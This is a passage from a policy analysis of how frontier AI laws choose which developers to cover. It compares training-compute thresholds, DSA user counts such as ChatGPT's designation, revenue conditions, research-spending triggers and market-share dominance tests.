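The Digital Markets Act picks out firms by their user numbers and turnover. Most frontier AI laws instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations with decimal numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, about 53,000 chips would need a week to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, and ten weeks to reach the US threshold of 10^26.

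### Why compute became the usual trigger

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute threshold in October 2023, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU adopted its own threshold in June 2024. California's legislature later passed SB 1047, a forerunner of SB 53 that used the same 10^26 figure, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

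One advantage of compute is that a developer knows early how much a model will use. Before a large training run, the developer must choose the model's size and the amount of data, and reserve the chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, estimates that a developer typically knows whether a model will pass a threshold one to three weeks before the main training run starts. The run takes two to six months, so a regulator can learn about a model months before anyone can test it or buy access to it.

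Outsiders can also check the figure, at least in principle. A cloud company that rents chips to a developer knows how many chips the developer used and for how long, and can report this without seeing the model's design. But governments have not set up such checks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US order and the UK's voluntary scheme all relied on developers' self-reported figures. Cloud billing records could provide an independent check, but each cloud company sees only its own customers, and a developer with its own data centers may not use one. Erben and colleagues add that the EU AI Act does not clearly authorize regulators to demand cloud companies' data.

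The third reason is that compute has tracked capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and how well it predicts the next piece of text. Erben and colleagues show that larger training runs went with better predictions across 231 language models. Better prediction tends to bring better results on practical tasks overall, but compute is an unreliable guide to any single task. This is a weakness for a safety law because finding a software flaw or guiding someone through a virology procedure is a specific skill, and two models trained with the same compute may differ in it.

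Compute thresholds also exclude nearly all universities and small companies, because a training run near either threshold costs millions of dollars, so they don't need a separate exemption.

### Counting the operations

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. The training text comes in tokens, which are short pieces of words. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training compute is therefore approximately

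C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these N includes only the active ones.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly ten times the EU threshold but 4 percent below the US one. Training the same model on 42 trillion tokens would put it over the US threshold.

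The formula is a rule of thumb, and its error can matter near a threshold. It leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. They call this difference small, and it is small for a model far from any threshold. If the detailed figure for the 400-billion-parameter model were higher in the same proportion, it would be about 1.03 × 10^26, putting the developer over the US threshold.

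The other way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a family of models, applies this method to each stage of training. In one stage, 16 chips ran for 10,674 seconds at about 30 percent of a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, which comes to 1.15 × 10^20 operations. The total for all stages of the largest model is 4.6 × 10^23 operations, or 7.1 × 10^23 if the chips had run at full speed throughout. Both totals are less than a tenth of the EU threshold, so the developer could conclude from arithmetic alone that the model did not meet it.

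Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it works for any training technique and doesn't reveal the model's design. They also suggest that developers report both estimates so that a regulator can look into any mismatch. The two methods usually agree, and they differ by at most a factor of two.

A law must also specify which operations count toward the threshold. Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Later adjustments, such as fine-tuning on selected examples, usually added about 1 percent to the compute used, and many firms repeat them on the same model. The EU instead counts activities meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a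 model practices tasks and learns from a score. More recent evidence supports the broader rule. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, report that about 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 was used after pre-training. They recommend counting everything that changes the released model's parameters unless there is a clear reason to exclude it.

### The European and American rules

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches the capabilities of the most advanced models, and on that basis presumes that it poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold, and can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become responsible for it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons,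 the Commission's AI Office presumes that the company is responsible if the modification uses more than a third of the threshold amount of compute, though in 2025 the office knew of no modification that large.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

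The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, without new legislation. Caputo reads the act as requiring the Commission to keep the criteria up to date with the technology (*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025). In July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). Erben and colleagues then recommended 10^26, arguing that the existing figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to a change (*AI model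 providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in September, according to Ansari (*Beyond Training*, 2026).

The California, New York and Illinois laws all use the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, would put it into federal law, alongside a revenue condition like California's. Maldonado notes that no model on the market had reached the threshold when the order adopted it, and finds no strong technical basis for the number.

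Legislators have tried additions to the threshold and dropped them. The final version of SB 1047 covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, plus modified versions of those models if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. New York's law originally had a $100 million cost condition too, and it covered models that a developer had derived from a larger one. New York dropped both provisions in March 2026, when it adopted California's wording. California officials must reassess the state's definitions every year, but unlike the European Commission, they cannot change the threshold themselves.

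### A first filter

Heim and Koessler, the best-known defenders of compute thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. They would use it to decide which developers must notify the authorities and test their models, and then decide which precautions are necessary based on the test results.

Suppose two developers each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and tests show that only the first model can help a novice with dangerous laboratory work. Under Heim and Koessler's approach, both developers pay for the tests, but only the first developer has to restrict its model. A regulator could require precautions from both before the results are in, as long as it can lift them later. Pistillo and colleagues likewise describe a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and want any law that uses one to include a way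 to update it.

Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and direct risk estimates would be better measures. But a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, and testing every model is expensive. A first filter has to be cheap and usable early, even if that makes it less accurate.

The existing laws mostly tie a developer's precautions to test results, through the developer's safety framework. This answers much of the complaint that compute thresholds cover harmless models, because the developer of such a model must complete paperwork and run tests but need not face restrictions on the model's use.

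The argument does little to address under-inclusion, because the law never requires a dangerous model below the threshold to undergo the test that would reveal the danger. The EU can designate such a model if the Commission learns of it, but California's law gives officials no similar power.

### Efficiency, distillation and thinking time

Developers keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance by improving data, designs and training methods. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today, and the amount halves every year. After one year a developer could reach it with 6 × 10^25 operations, below the US threshold, and after four years with 7.5 × 10^24, below the EU threshold too. The capability might be just as dangerous, but the law would no longer require anyone to check for it.

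Erben and colleagues reply that leading companies have tended to use their efficiency gains to train larger models. These companies therefore stay above a fixed threshold, while those that reach the same capability later, with less compute, fall below it. Whether this is a failure depends on what a law means by "frontier". A threshold meant to capture the most advanced models can rise as training runs grow. To cover every model above a certain level of danger, it would have to fall as methods improve, which would bring in many more developers.

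There are other reasons to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler note that experience may show models just above it to be safe, and that less wealthy developers can reach it as computing gets cheaper. Society may also become better at withstanding attacks or accidents. A legislature cannot both raise and lower a single threshold, so it has to choose which aim the threshold serves.

Distillation lets a developer avoid the cost of a large training run by training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger, capable one. The smaller model takes on much of the larger one's behavior. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above writes 12 trillion tokens of training text for a 30-billion-parameter model. By the 6 × N × D formula, training the smaller model takes only about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 9.6 × 10^24. Because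 the EU counts the generation of artificial data, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, just above its threshold. If the law counted only the smaller model's own training, the model would be far below the threshold. Neither total includes the compute used to train the larger model, and both are well below the US threshold.

Maldonado lists other ways to derive a cheaper model, such as pruning, which removes the parameters that matter least. A developer may use these methods simply to save money, so a model can fall below the threshold even if its developer isn't trying to avoid the law.

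A model's performance also depends on how much computation it uses when it answers, which does not add to its training compute. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before giving an answer, and a user can have a model try a problem many times and keep the best result. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs about 8 × 10^16 operations on one answer, a hundred times as many as for a 1,000-token reply.

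Ansari finds that the EU act, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary scheme attached no duty to the compute a model uses when it answers. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers, though this figure is an illustration rather than a measurement. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Even at the low end, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26.

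Caputo concluded in 2025 that the EU threshold might not capture the source of new capabilities if progress came mainly from reasoning. This is only partly right, because reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, and both the EU and California count that training. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for outside audits of AI companies, distinguishes reinforcement learning from the compute used in answering and says that both have become more important relative to pre-training. The thresholds can cover reinforcement learning if its compute is counted carefully, but they miss the compute used in answering, which a developer or customer can keep increasing after the model's legal status is settled.

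### How many models are above each line

The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, in a list that runs to about mid-2025. It could not rule out another 22. Only two had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

Epoch AI estimated training compute from model size and data, or from hardware and training time, where developers had published them. Otherwise it often used the model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this second method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 instead of the true 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold. Epoch AI rated only nine of the 33 entries as high-precision.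 Outsiders can thus identify very large training runs, but for models near a threshold they still depend on what developers disclose.

The 33 models on the list came from 12 developers, including Aramco, the Saudi oil company, and Inflection, a smaller American company, so the EU threshold reached well beyond the leading AI companies. The US threshold may have missed some of those leading companies. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below 10^26, and had no numerical estimate for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

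For later dates there are projections, all of them from 2025:

| Projection | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | – | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start with the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 30 to 40 percent of that compute to training models for release, and divide this share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts with the largest training run, which it projects from investment, chip prices and training time. It then uses past patterns to estimate how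 many other models will come close to that size. Its ranges come from a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario for AI investment and development.

Both projections extrapolate past trends, and neither predicts how many models a law will cover. The EU act does not apply to a model offered only in China, for example, and one developer may have built many of the models. The uncertainty is large even over short periods. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 for three dates up to August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007.

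Still, every projection has the number of models above the thresholds rising quickly, which makes regulators' work harder in practice. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Kumar and Manning's middle estimate for the end of 2028 is equivalent to more than four models above the EU threshold for each of those staff. Erben and colleagues want thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 might not achieve this for long, since Epoch AI's middle projection has more than 20 models above that level by the start of 2027.

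A threshold could instead move with the largest training run. If the law applied to every model within a factor of ten of the largest, Kumar and Manning expect it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. On Epoch AI's list, with Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25, and six of the models with numerical estimates would have been above it. Such a rule is relative, which is one of the main attractions of a dominance test, and it doesn't require anyone to define a market. However, one company's training run would change the duties of all the others, who could not plan for it. The rule would also release older models from the duties as the largest run grew, even if those models were no safer.

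### What the threshold still does well

A compute threshold is still good at ruling developers out. Nearly every company that uses or adapts AI is so far below 10^25 operations that it can confirm in an afternoon that it falls under the threshold, as the developer of Thomson did. A dominance test would also spare most small companies, but one with a strong position in a narrow product market might need lawyers and economists to find out whether it was covered.

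A compute threshold also gives early notice of the largest new models. It can cover a newcomer's model before the newcomer has any customers, which a dominance test cannot do. This is a strong reason to keep compute in the law even if legislators add other tests.

A low compute figure is now weaker evidence that a model is safe. When capability came mostly from pre-training, a developer far below the threshold was unlikely to have a model that could cause a catastrophe. Efficiency gains, distillation and longer reasoning have made that less certain. Passing the threshold is still a good reason to test a model, but models below it may need testing too.

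## User counts, revenue and research spending

A regulator can find out a company's user count, revenue and research spending without deciding whether the company has market power. These figures measure different kinds of size. A laboratory can spend billions on research before it has any customers, and a popular chatbot may run on a model that another company built.

### How ChatGPT became a very large search engine

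The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law separate from the Digital Markets Act, deals with illegal and harmful material online. Its strictest tier covers services that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These are called very large online platforms, which spread material supplied by users, as Facebook does, and very large online search engines. Providers publish their own user figures every six months. When a figure reaches 45 million, the European Commission designates the service, and the stricter duties begin four months after it notifies the provider. A service can leave the tier if its audience shrinks. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a webcam site, in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

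OpenAI added a search feature to its chatbot, ChatGPT, in October 2024. It first declared 11.2 million monthly EU users of the feature, then 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. For the six months to September 2025 the figure was 120.4 million, more than two and a half times the threshold. In October 2025, a Commission spokesperson said that an assessment had begun (Euronews, 2025). The Commission was still assessing the service in late April 2026, when OpenAI declared about 159 million users, according to Brandstätter (2026), in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, citing 159.1 million users.

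Nobody disputed that ChatGPT had enough users, but it was hard to decide what kind of service it is. The DSA, which legislators finished shortly before ChatGPT was released, regulates intermediaries, which carry or store what other people provide. It defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. Lorente and Gardhouse argued in *Between search and platform* (2026) that ChatGPT fits this definition when it looks things up online, which it does for 46 percent of queries by one estimate they cite. They thought even its answers from memory serve the same purpose, because training compresses much of the internet into the model's parameters. Joan Barata, a scholar of online speech law, objected in Tech Policy Press's *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA* that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly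 search. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web when it responds to users.

The legal category also determines whom to count. An active user of a search engine is someone who submits a query and sees information that the service has indexed, so OpenAI declares only its search users. PYMNTS reported that a spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the figures include no other use of ChatGPT. The 159.1 million therefore excludes people who use the chatbot only to draft letters or write software. Similarly, the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 based on the 51.7 million users of Channels, a feature for public broadcasts.

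It is less clear whether the duties also stop at search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, contrasts a request to name the candidates in a local election, which the act should now cover, with a conversation about whom to vote for, which it may not. But a designated provider must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function is arguably one. Stan also points out that platform law protects companies from liability for material that users upload, so calling ChatGPT a platform would have wrongly implied that its output comes from somebody else.

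From January 2027, OpenAI must assess the service's risks every year and before adding a function likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include illegal content and harm to children, users' well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI must reduce the risks it finds, pay for an independent yearly audit, keep a public archive of advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates of the yearly cost to one large platform ranging from $150 million to €260 million.

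Much of this resembles the extra safety duties in frontier AI laws, but the DSA covers a service's effects on its audience. A model's ability to help with a weapon might come up under public security, but OpenAI would be assessing a service that already had tens of millions of users. The threshold also takes effect slowly for new kinds of product. By January 2027, more than fourteen months will have passed since OpenAI first declared a figure above 45 million. Its latest figure, for the six months to September 2026, is 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

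### Who counts as a user

Zalando, a fashion retailer based in Berlin, sells its own stock and lets other companies sell through its website. Only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA, because it involves displaying information from third parties. In 2023 Zalando declared about 83.3 million monthly users for the whole site. It could not tell how many had looked at other sellers' goods, but those goods made up 37 percent of its sales by value. Pinsent Masons' *EU retailers get online platforms regulation clarification* explains that Zalando multiplied the two numbers to get 30.8 million, well below the threshold for designation. The Commission instead used the figure for the whole site, 83 million, and designated Zalando.

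The General Court upheld Zalando's designation in September 2025. A person counts as an active user after seeing third-party information, whether or not they buy anything, so a share of sales was the wrong measure. If 37 percent of the products on display came from other sellers and each visitor looked at ten products at random, the chance of seeing none from another seller would be 0.63^10, or about 1 percent. About 82 million of the 83.3 million visitors would then count. The court did not need such an estimate, because Zalando could not separate the visitors who had been exposed to third-party information from those who had not, and the Commission could therefore treat them all as exposed (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation*, 2025).

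This rule favors firms that keep good records. OpenAI can apparently distinguish people who use ChatGPT's search from those who do not. If it could not, the Commission might use the reasoning in *Zalando* to count everyone who opens the chatbot.

Zalando also complained that the law does not explain how to count users. The EU legislature had expected the Commission to adopt detailed rules, but the Commission has not done so. The court held that the act is clear enough without them, since each provider can choose a reliable method that does not underestimate its audience. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) notes that providers therefore count in different ways, and their figures may not be comparable. This matters little for a service at three times the threshold, but it could matter a good deal for Roblox, a games platform with 46.6 million declared users that the Commission designated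 on the same day as ChatGPT.

Zalando also argued that audience size is a poor way to identify dangerous platforms. The court replied that a marketplace with 45 million users can expose a significant part of the population to dangerous or illegal goods, and that the measure was not "manifestly inappropriate". This lenient standard allows a legislature to use a rough proxy, so meeting it does not establish that larger services are more dangerous. Zalando appealed in November 2025, and its grounds include the presumption about exposure, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026). Amazon, which had declared more than 45 million users for its store, lost its own challenge the same month.

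User counts raise problems for AI products that they don't raise for a clothes shop. Many people use a developer's model through another company's software and may not know whose model it is, so the count for the developer's own chatbot misses them. A count of people also gives equal weight to a student who asks one question a month and a customer who runs a thousand AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) from a single account.

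### Reach in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses customer numbers more cautiously, as one factor among several when the Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the act lists what the Commission must take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or related quantities such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
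- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on tests of capability, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its impact on the internal market because of its reach
- the number of registered end users.

The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact because of its reach once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption is weaker than the one for compute, which by itself brings a developer under the duties unless the developer rebuts it. Reaching 10,000 business users meets one of seven criteria, and the Commission must still decide whether the criteria taken together justify designation.

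The Digital Markets Act also sets a threshold of 10,000 business users for its gatekeepers, but it counts those active during the year, whereas the AI Act counts registered ones. Ten thousand companies that each opened an account and tried a model once would therefore satisfy the AI Act's presumption. The AI Act's annex gives no number for end users.

In October 2023, Spain proposed a separate tier for general-purpose AI systems, based on scale of use alone. Spain was then chairing the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. A system would have entered the tier once it had 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, and its provider would have had extra duties, including outside testing. The final act dropped this tier and kept the business-user figure only in the annex.

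The Spanish proposal had one tier for very capable models and another for widely used systems, so a mediocre but popular chatbot could have been placed in the second. Annex XIII of the final act combines these concerns, and the Commission has to weigh popularity against parameters and test scores with no rule for how much each should count. This gives the Commission flexibility, but a developer below the compute threshold cannot work out beforehand whether the Commission will designate it.

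### The $500 million condition

American law uses revenue more narrowly. The $500 million condition in California's SB 53, which New York and Illinois copied, counts the gross revenue that the developer and its affiliates earned from any business in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner.

In these laws, revenue cannot bring a company under the duties by itself. It can only exempt a company that meets the compute threshold. The complaint that revenue tests catch large firms from other industries therefore applies less here. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales has no duties unless it has also trained a model that meets the compute threshold. If an oil company trained such a model, its oil revenue would count, which seems right because it could easily afford to comply.

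The same design means the revenue condition can only increase under-inclusion. If ten developers have passed the compute threshold and three earn too little, those three are exempt from the heaviest duties, whatever their models can do. They still have the lighter reporting duties but do not have to write and publish a safety framework.

A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million in chip rental, before salaries, data or failed experiments. This assumes a modern AI chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 1.4 × 10^18 an hour, so that the run takes some 70 million chip-hours at $2 each. Hardly any company with sales of less than $500 million can pay that much, and those that can are mostly laboratories funded by investors. Because they can spend that much despite low revenue, the usual reason for sparing small firms, that they cannot afford to comply, applies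 to them only weakly.

The condition is also based on the previous calendar year's revenue, which delays its effect. If a laboratory released a very successful model in January 2028 and its revenue rose from $200 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028, California would not treat it as a large developer until January 2029. By then, customers would have been using the model for a year. The delay affects the fastest-growing companies, which may be releasing much stronger models every few months, but not established ones, which will have passed $500 million long ago.

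Revenue is a practical measure because companies already calculate it for their accounts and auditors check it. It also does not depend on how a chatbot searches the web or how many operations a failed training run took. It is a reasonable test of whether a firm can bear a cost, though it would be useful to count money raised from investors too. Revenue does not measure how dangerous a model is, and California relies on the compute threshold for that.

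### Covering firms by what they spend on research

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for a developer-based trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They reach it largely by ruling out alternatives, starting with the amount of compute used to train a model. Besides the trouble with reasoning models, they think lawmakers would have to settle awkward questions about what counts. Lawmakers would have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether everything a model does for customers becomes training if it keeps learning after release. If a developer used a covered model to discover a more efficient design and then built a smaller model with it, they would also have to decide whether the smaller model should have the same legal status as the larger one. States could answer these questions differently,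 so the same model might be covered in one state and not in another.

A law could instead refer directly to dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that experts still disagree about how to measure these properties, which may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. Such a trigger would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since only those that found one would take on new duties.

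They also reject rules that depend mainly on how people use AI. Users can do little about deceptive behavior that arose in training, and may be its victims. Rules on use can also apply very broadly. They examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments when AI had a material effect on decisions such as hiring. As they read it, a small business might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post.

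Finally, they argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a developer's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its security. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, one model might be highly capable of acting on its own but know nothing secret about biology, while a much weaker one has that knowledge. Neither might look alarming in a test, but someone inside the company could connect them.

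Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that regulation should focus on the company. They compare AI with finance, where regulators supervise banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They think AI developers are more like banks because developers continually change their models and the software around them.

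One sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the preceding calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Its proposers offer the figure only as an illustration, and say that a law could count spending on compute alone. They expect such a trigger to need less frequent revision, because the list of leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the technology. Legislators without technical training can also understand it. It would exempt startups and let a small regulator concentrate on the five to ten American companies the proposers had in mind.

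Once the law covers a company, the law does not need to define what counts as a new model rather than an update. The developer could report at regular intervals on any significant new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or selling, and report earlier if it is about to make a decision that might greatly increase the risk.

Much of this supports duties that cover the whole company, whatever triggers them. A law could select developers by training compute and then require them to guard their secrets, vet employees and report on all their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a sensible intermediate step. The remaining arguments for using spending as the trigger are that it changes slowly and that it includes the cost of every method of improving a model, including methods that training compute misses.

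Three weeks earlier, in their work for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues considered generic developer-level thresholds generally undesirable at the time. Their objection about huge companies that are only experimenting with AI does not apply here, because such a company would spend less than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research.

Their point about small companies with risky models is harder to answer. DeepSeek, their example, put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips, so the full cost was certainly far higher. But it suggests that a capable developer might do a lot on a budget below a $1 billion trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede the point for a future in which developers well behind the frontier have dangerous capabilities. They would still want special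 rules for the leading companies, but say they have no "very good answer" for the rest.

A lower threshold, such as the $100 million in the federal blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would catch more of these companies. At either level, the law has to define spending. Suppose one laboratory buys $2 billion of chips and spreads the cost over five years in its accounts, while another rents the same computing power for $1.1 billion a year. If the law counts yearly expenses, the buyer has spent $400 million and the renter $1.1 billion, so a $1 billion threshold catches only the renter. If it counts cash paid, the buyer exceeds the threshold in the first year but perhaps not in the second. Companies also use the same chips for research and for serving customers, so someone has to divide the cost between the two uses.

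### Three hard cases

The measures differ most for developers that do not sell a popular product. The table compares how each would work as the only trigger.

| Case | User count | Group revenue | AI research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model used only inside its developer | Missed | Caught if the group earns enough from any business | Caught if the budget is large enough |
| A well-funded laboratory with no product | Missed | Missed, unless an affiliate earns enough | Caught if the budget is large enough |
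| An open-weight model with no user count | Usually missed | Caught only if the developer or an affiliate earns enough | Caught if the original developer's budget is large enough |

A developer might use its best model only internally, to write software, run experiments or trade on financial markets. The model would have no outside users, however much the company depended on it. A revenue test would cover a rich company in this position, but for reasons unconnected with the model. Research spending is the better measure, because the company pays for chips and staff while it is building the model. The part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger that covers planned spending could even apply to the developer before training begins.

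Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised $1 billion within months, when it had no product to sell. Investment is not revenue, so a laboratory like this could train a model above 10^26 operations and still fall outside California's heaviest duties. A spending trigger would cover it only if the threshold were low enough. A laboratory that spent $1 billion evenly over three years would spend about $333 million a year, which is above the federal blueprint's $100 million threshold but well below a $1 billion threshold.

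Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. Their users don't register with the developer, and download counts are a poor substitute because a hosting company may serve a million customers from one download, while another company's automated systems may download the model a thousand times. Revenue is also an unreliable measure, since the developer might earn a great deal from something else, as Meta does from advertising, or earn almost nothing. A spending trigger can cover the company that trained the model, but not a small group that downloads it, removes the safeguards for a few thousand dollars and puts the result online. That group would have few users, no revenue and hardly any research budget, even though its version might be the most dangerous in circulation.

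## Which AI developers a dominance test would catch

A dominance test compares a developer with its rivals, so an authority has to decide which rivals count. This is difficult for AI because a developer sells much the same model in several ways. OpenAI's models answer questions in ChatGPT, run inside other companies' software and write code for professional programmers. An authority could treat these as separate markets or as one, and the choice can change which developer leads and by how much. EU law presumes dominance at a market share of 50 percent, and dominance is generally unlikely below 40 percent.

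### Consumer assistants

OpenAI is the best candidate for dominance, in the market for consumer chatbots. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a monthly report by the marketing agency Momentic, uses traffic estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb. The websites of seven leading assistants had 10.68 billion visits in October 2026. ChatGPT had 56.6 percent of them, Google's Gemini 24.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude 11.7 percent, while DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot shared the rest. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 3,970, more than twice the level at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated.

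A year earlier, ChatGPT's share was 73.1 percent and the index was about 5,580. Its share fell over the year because Gemini's visits more than doubled and Claude's grew more than sixfold, while ChatGPT's own visits fell by only 2 percent. ChatGPT's share rose somewhat after May 2026, when it was 53.7 percent.

OpenAI falls below the threshold for presumed dominance if its market share is measured by users instead of visits. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* puts ChatGPT at 46.4 percent of users in May 2026, Gemini at 27.7 percent and Claude at 10.3 percent, using figures from Sensor Tower, an app-data company. On these figures, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be between 3,030 and 3,270, depending on how many other assistants share the remaining 15.6 percent. Sensor Tower (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of users first fell below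 half in March.

Measuring share by time spent instead of users would probably put OpenAI well above the threshold again. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that the average user spends about 215 minutes a month with ChatGPT, 120 with Claude and 100 with Gemini. Weighting the May user shares by those averages would give ChatGPT about 71 percent of the time spent on the three. The figure is rough because the averages and the shares may not cover the same period or devices.

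Some published shares are poor evidence of either. Statcounter, another analytics firm, put ChatGPT's share at 80.48 percent in September 2026 and 51.58 percent in October. Momentic thinks Statcounter's figures measure how often assistants send people to other websites, which would favor assistants that cite many links. App figures have also changed quickly, though less abruptly. Fortune (2026) reported estimates from the data firm Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in the year to January 2026.

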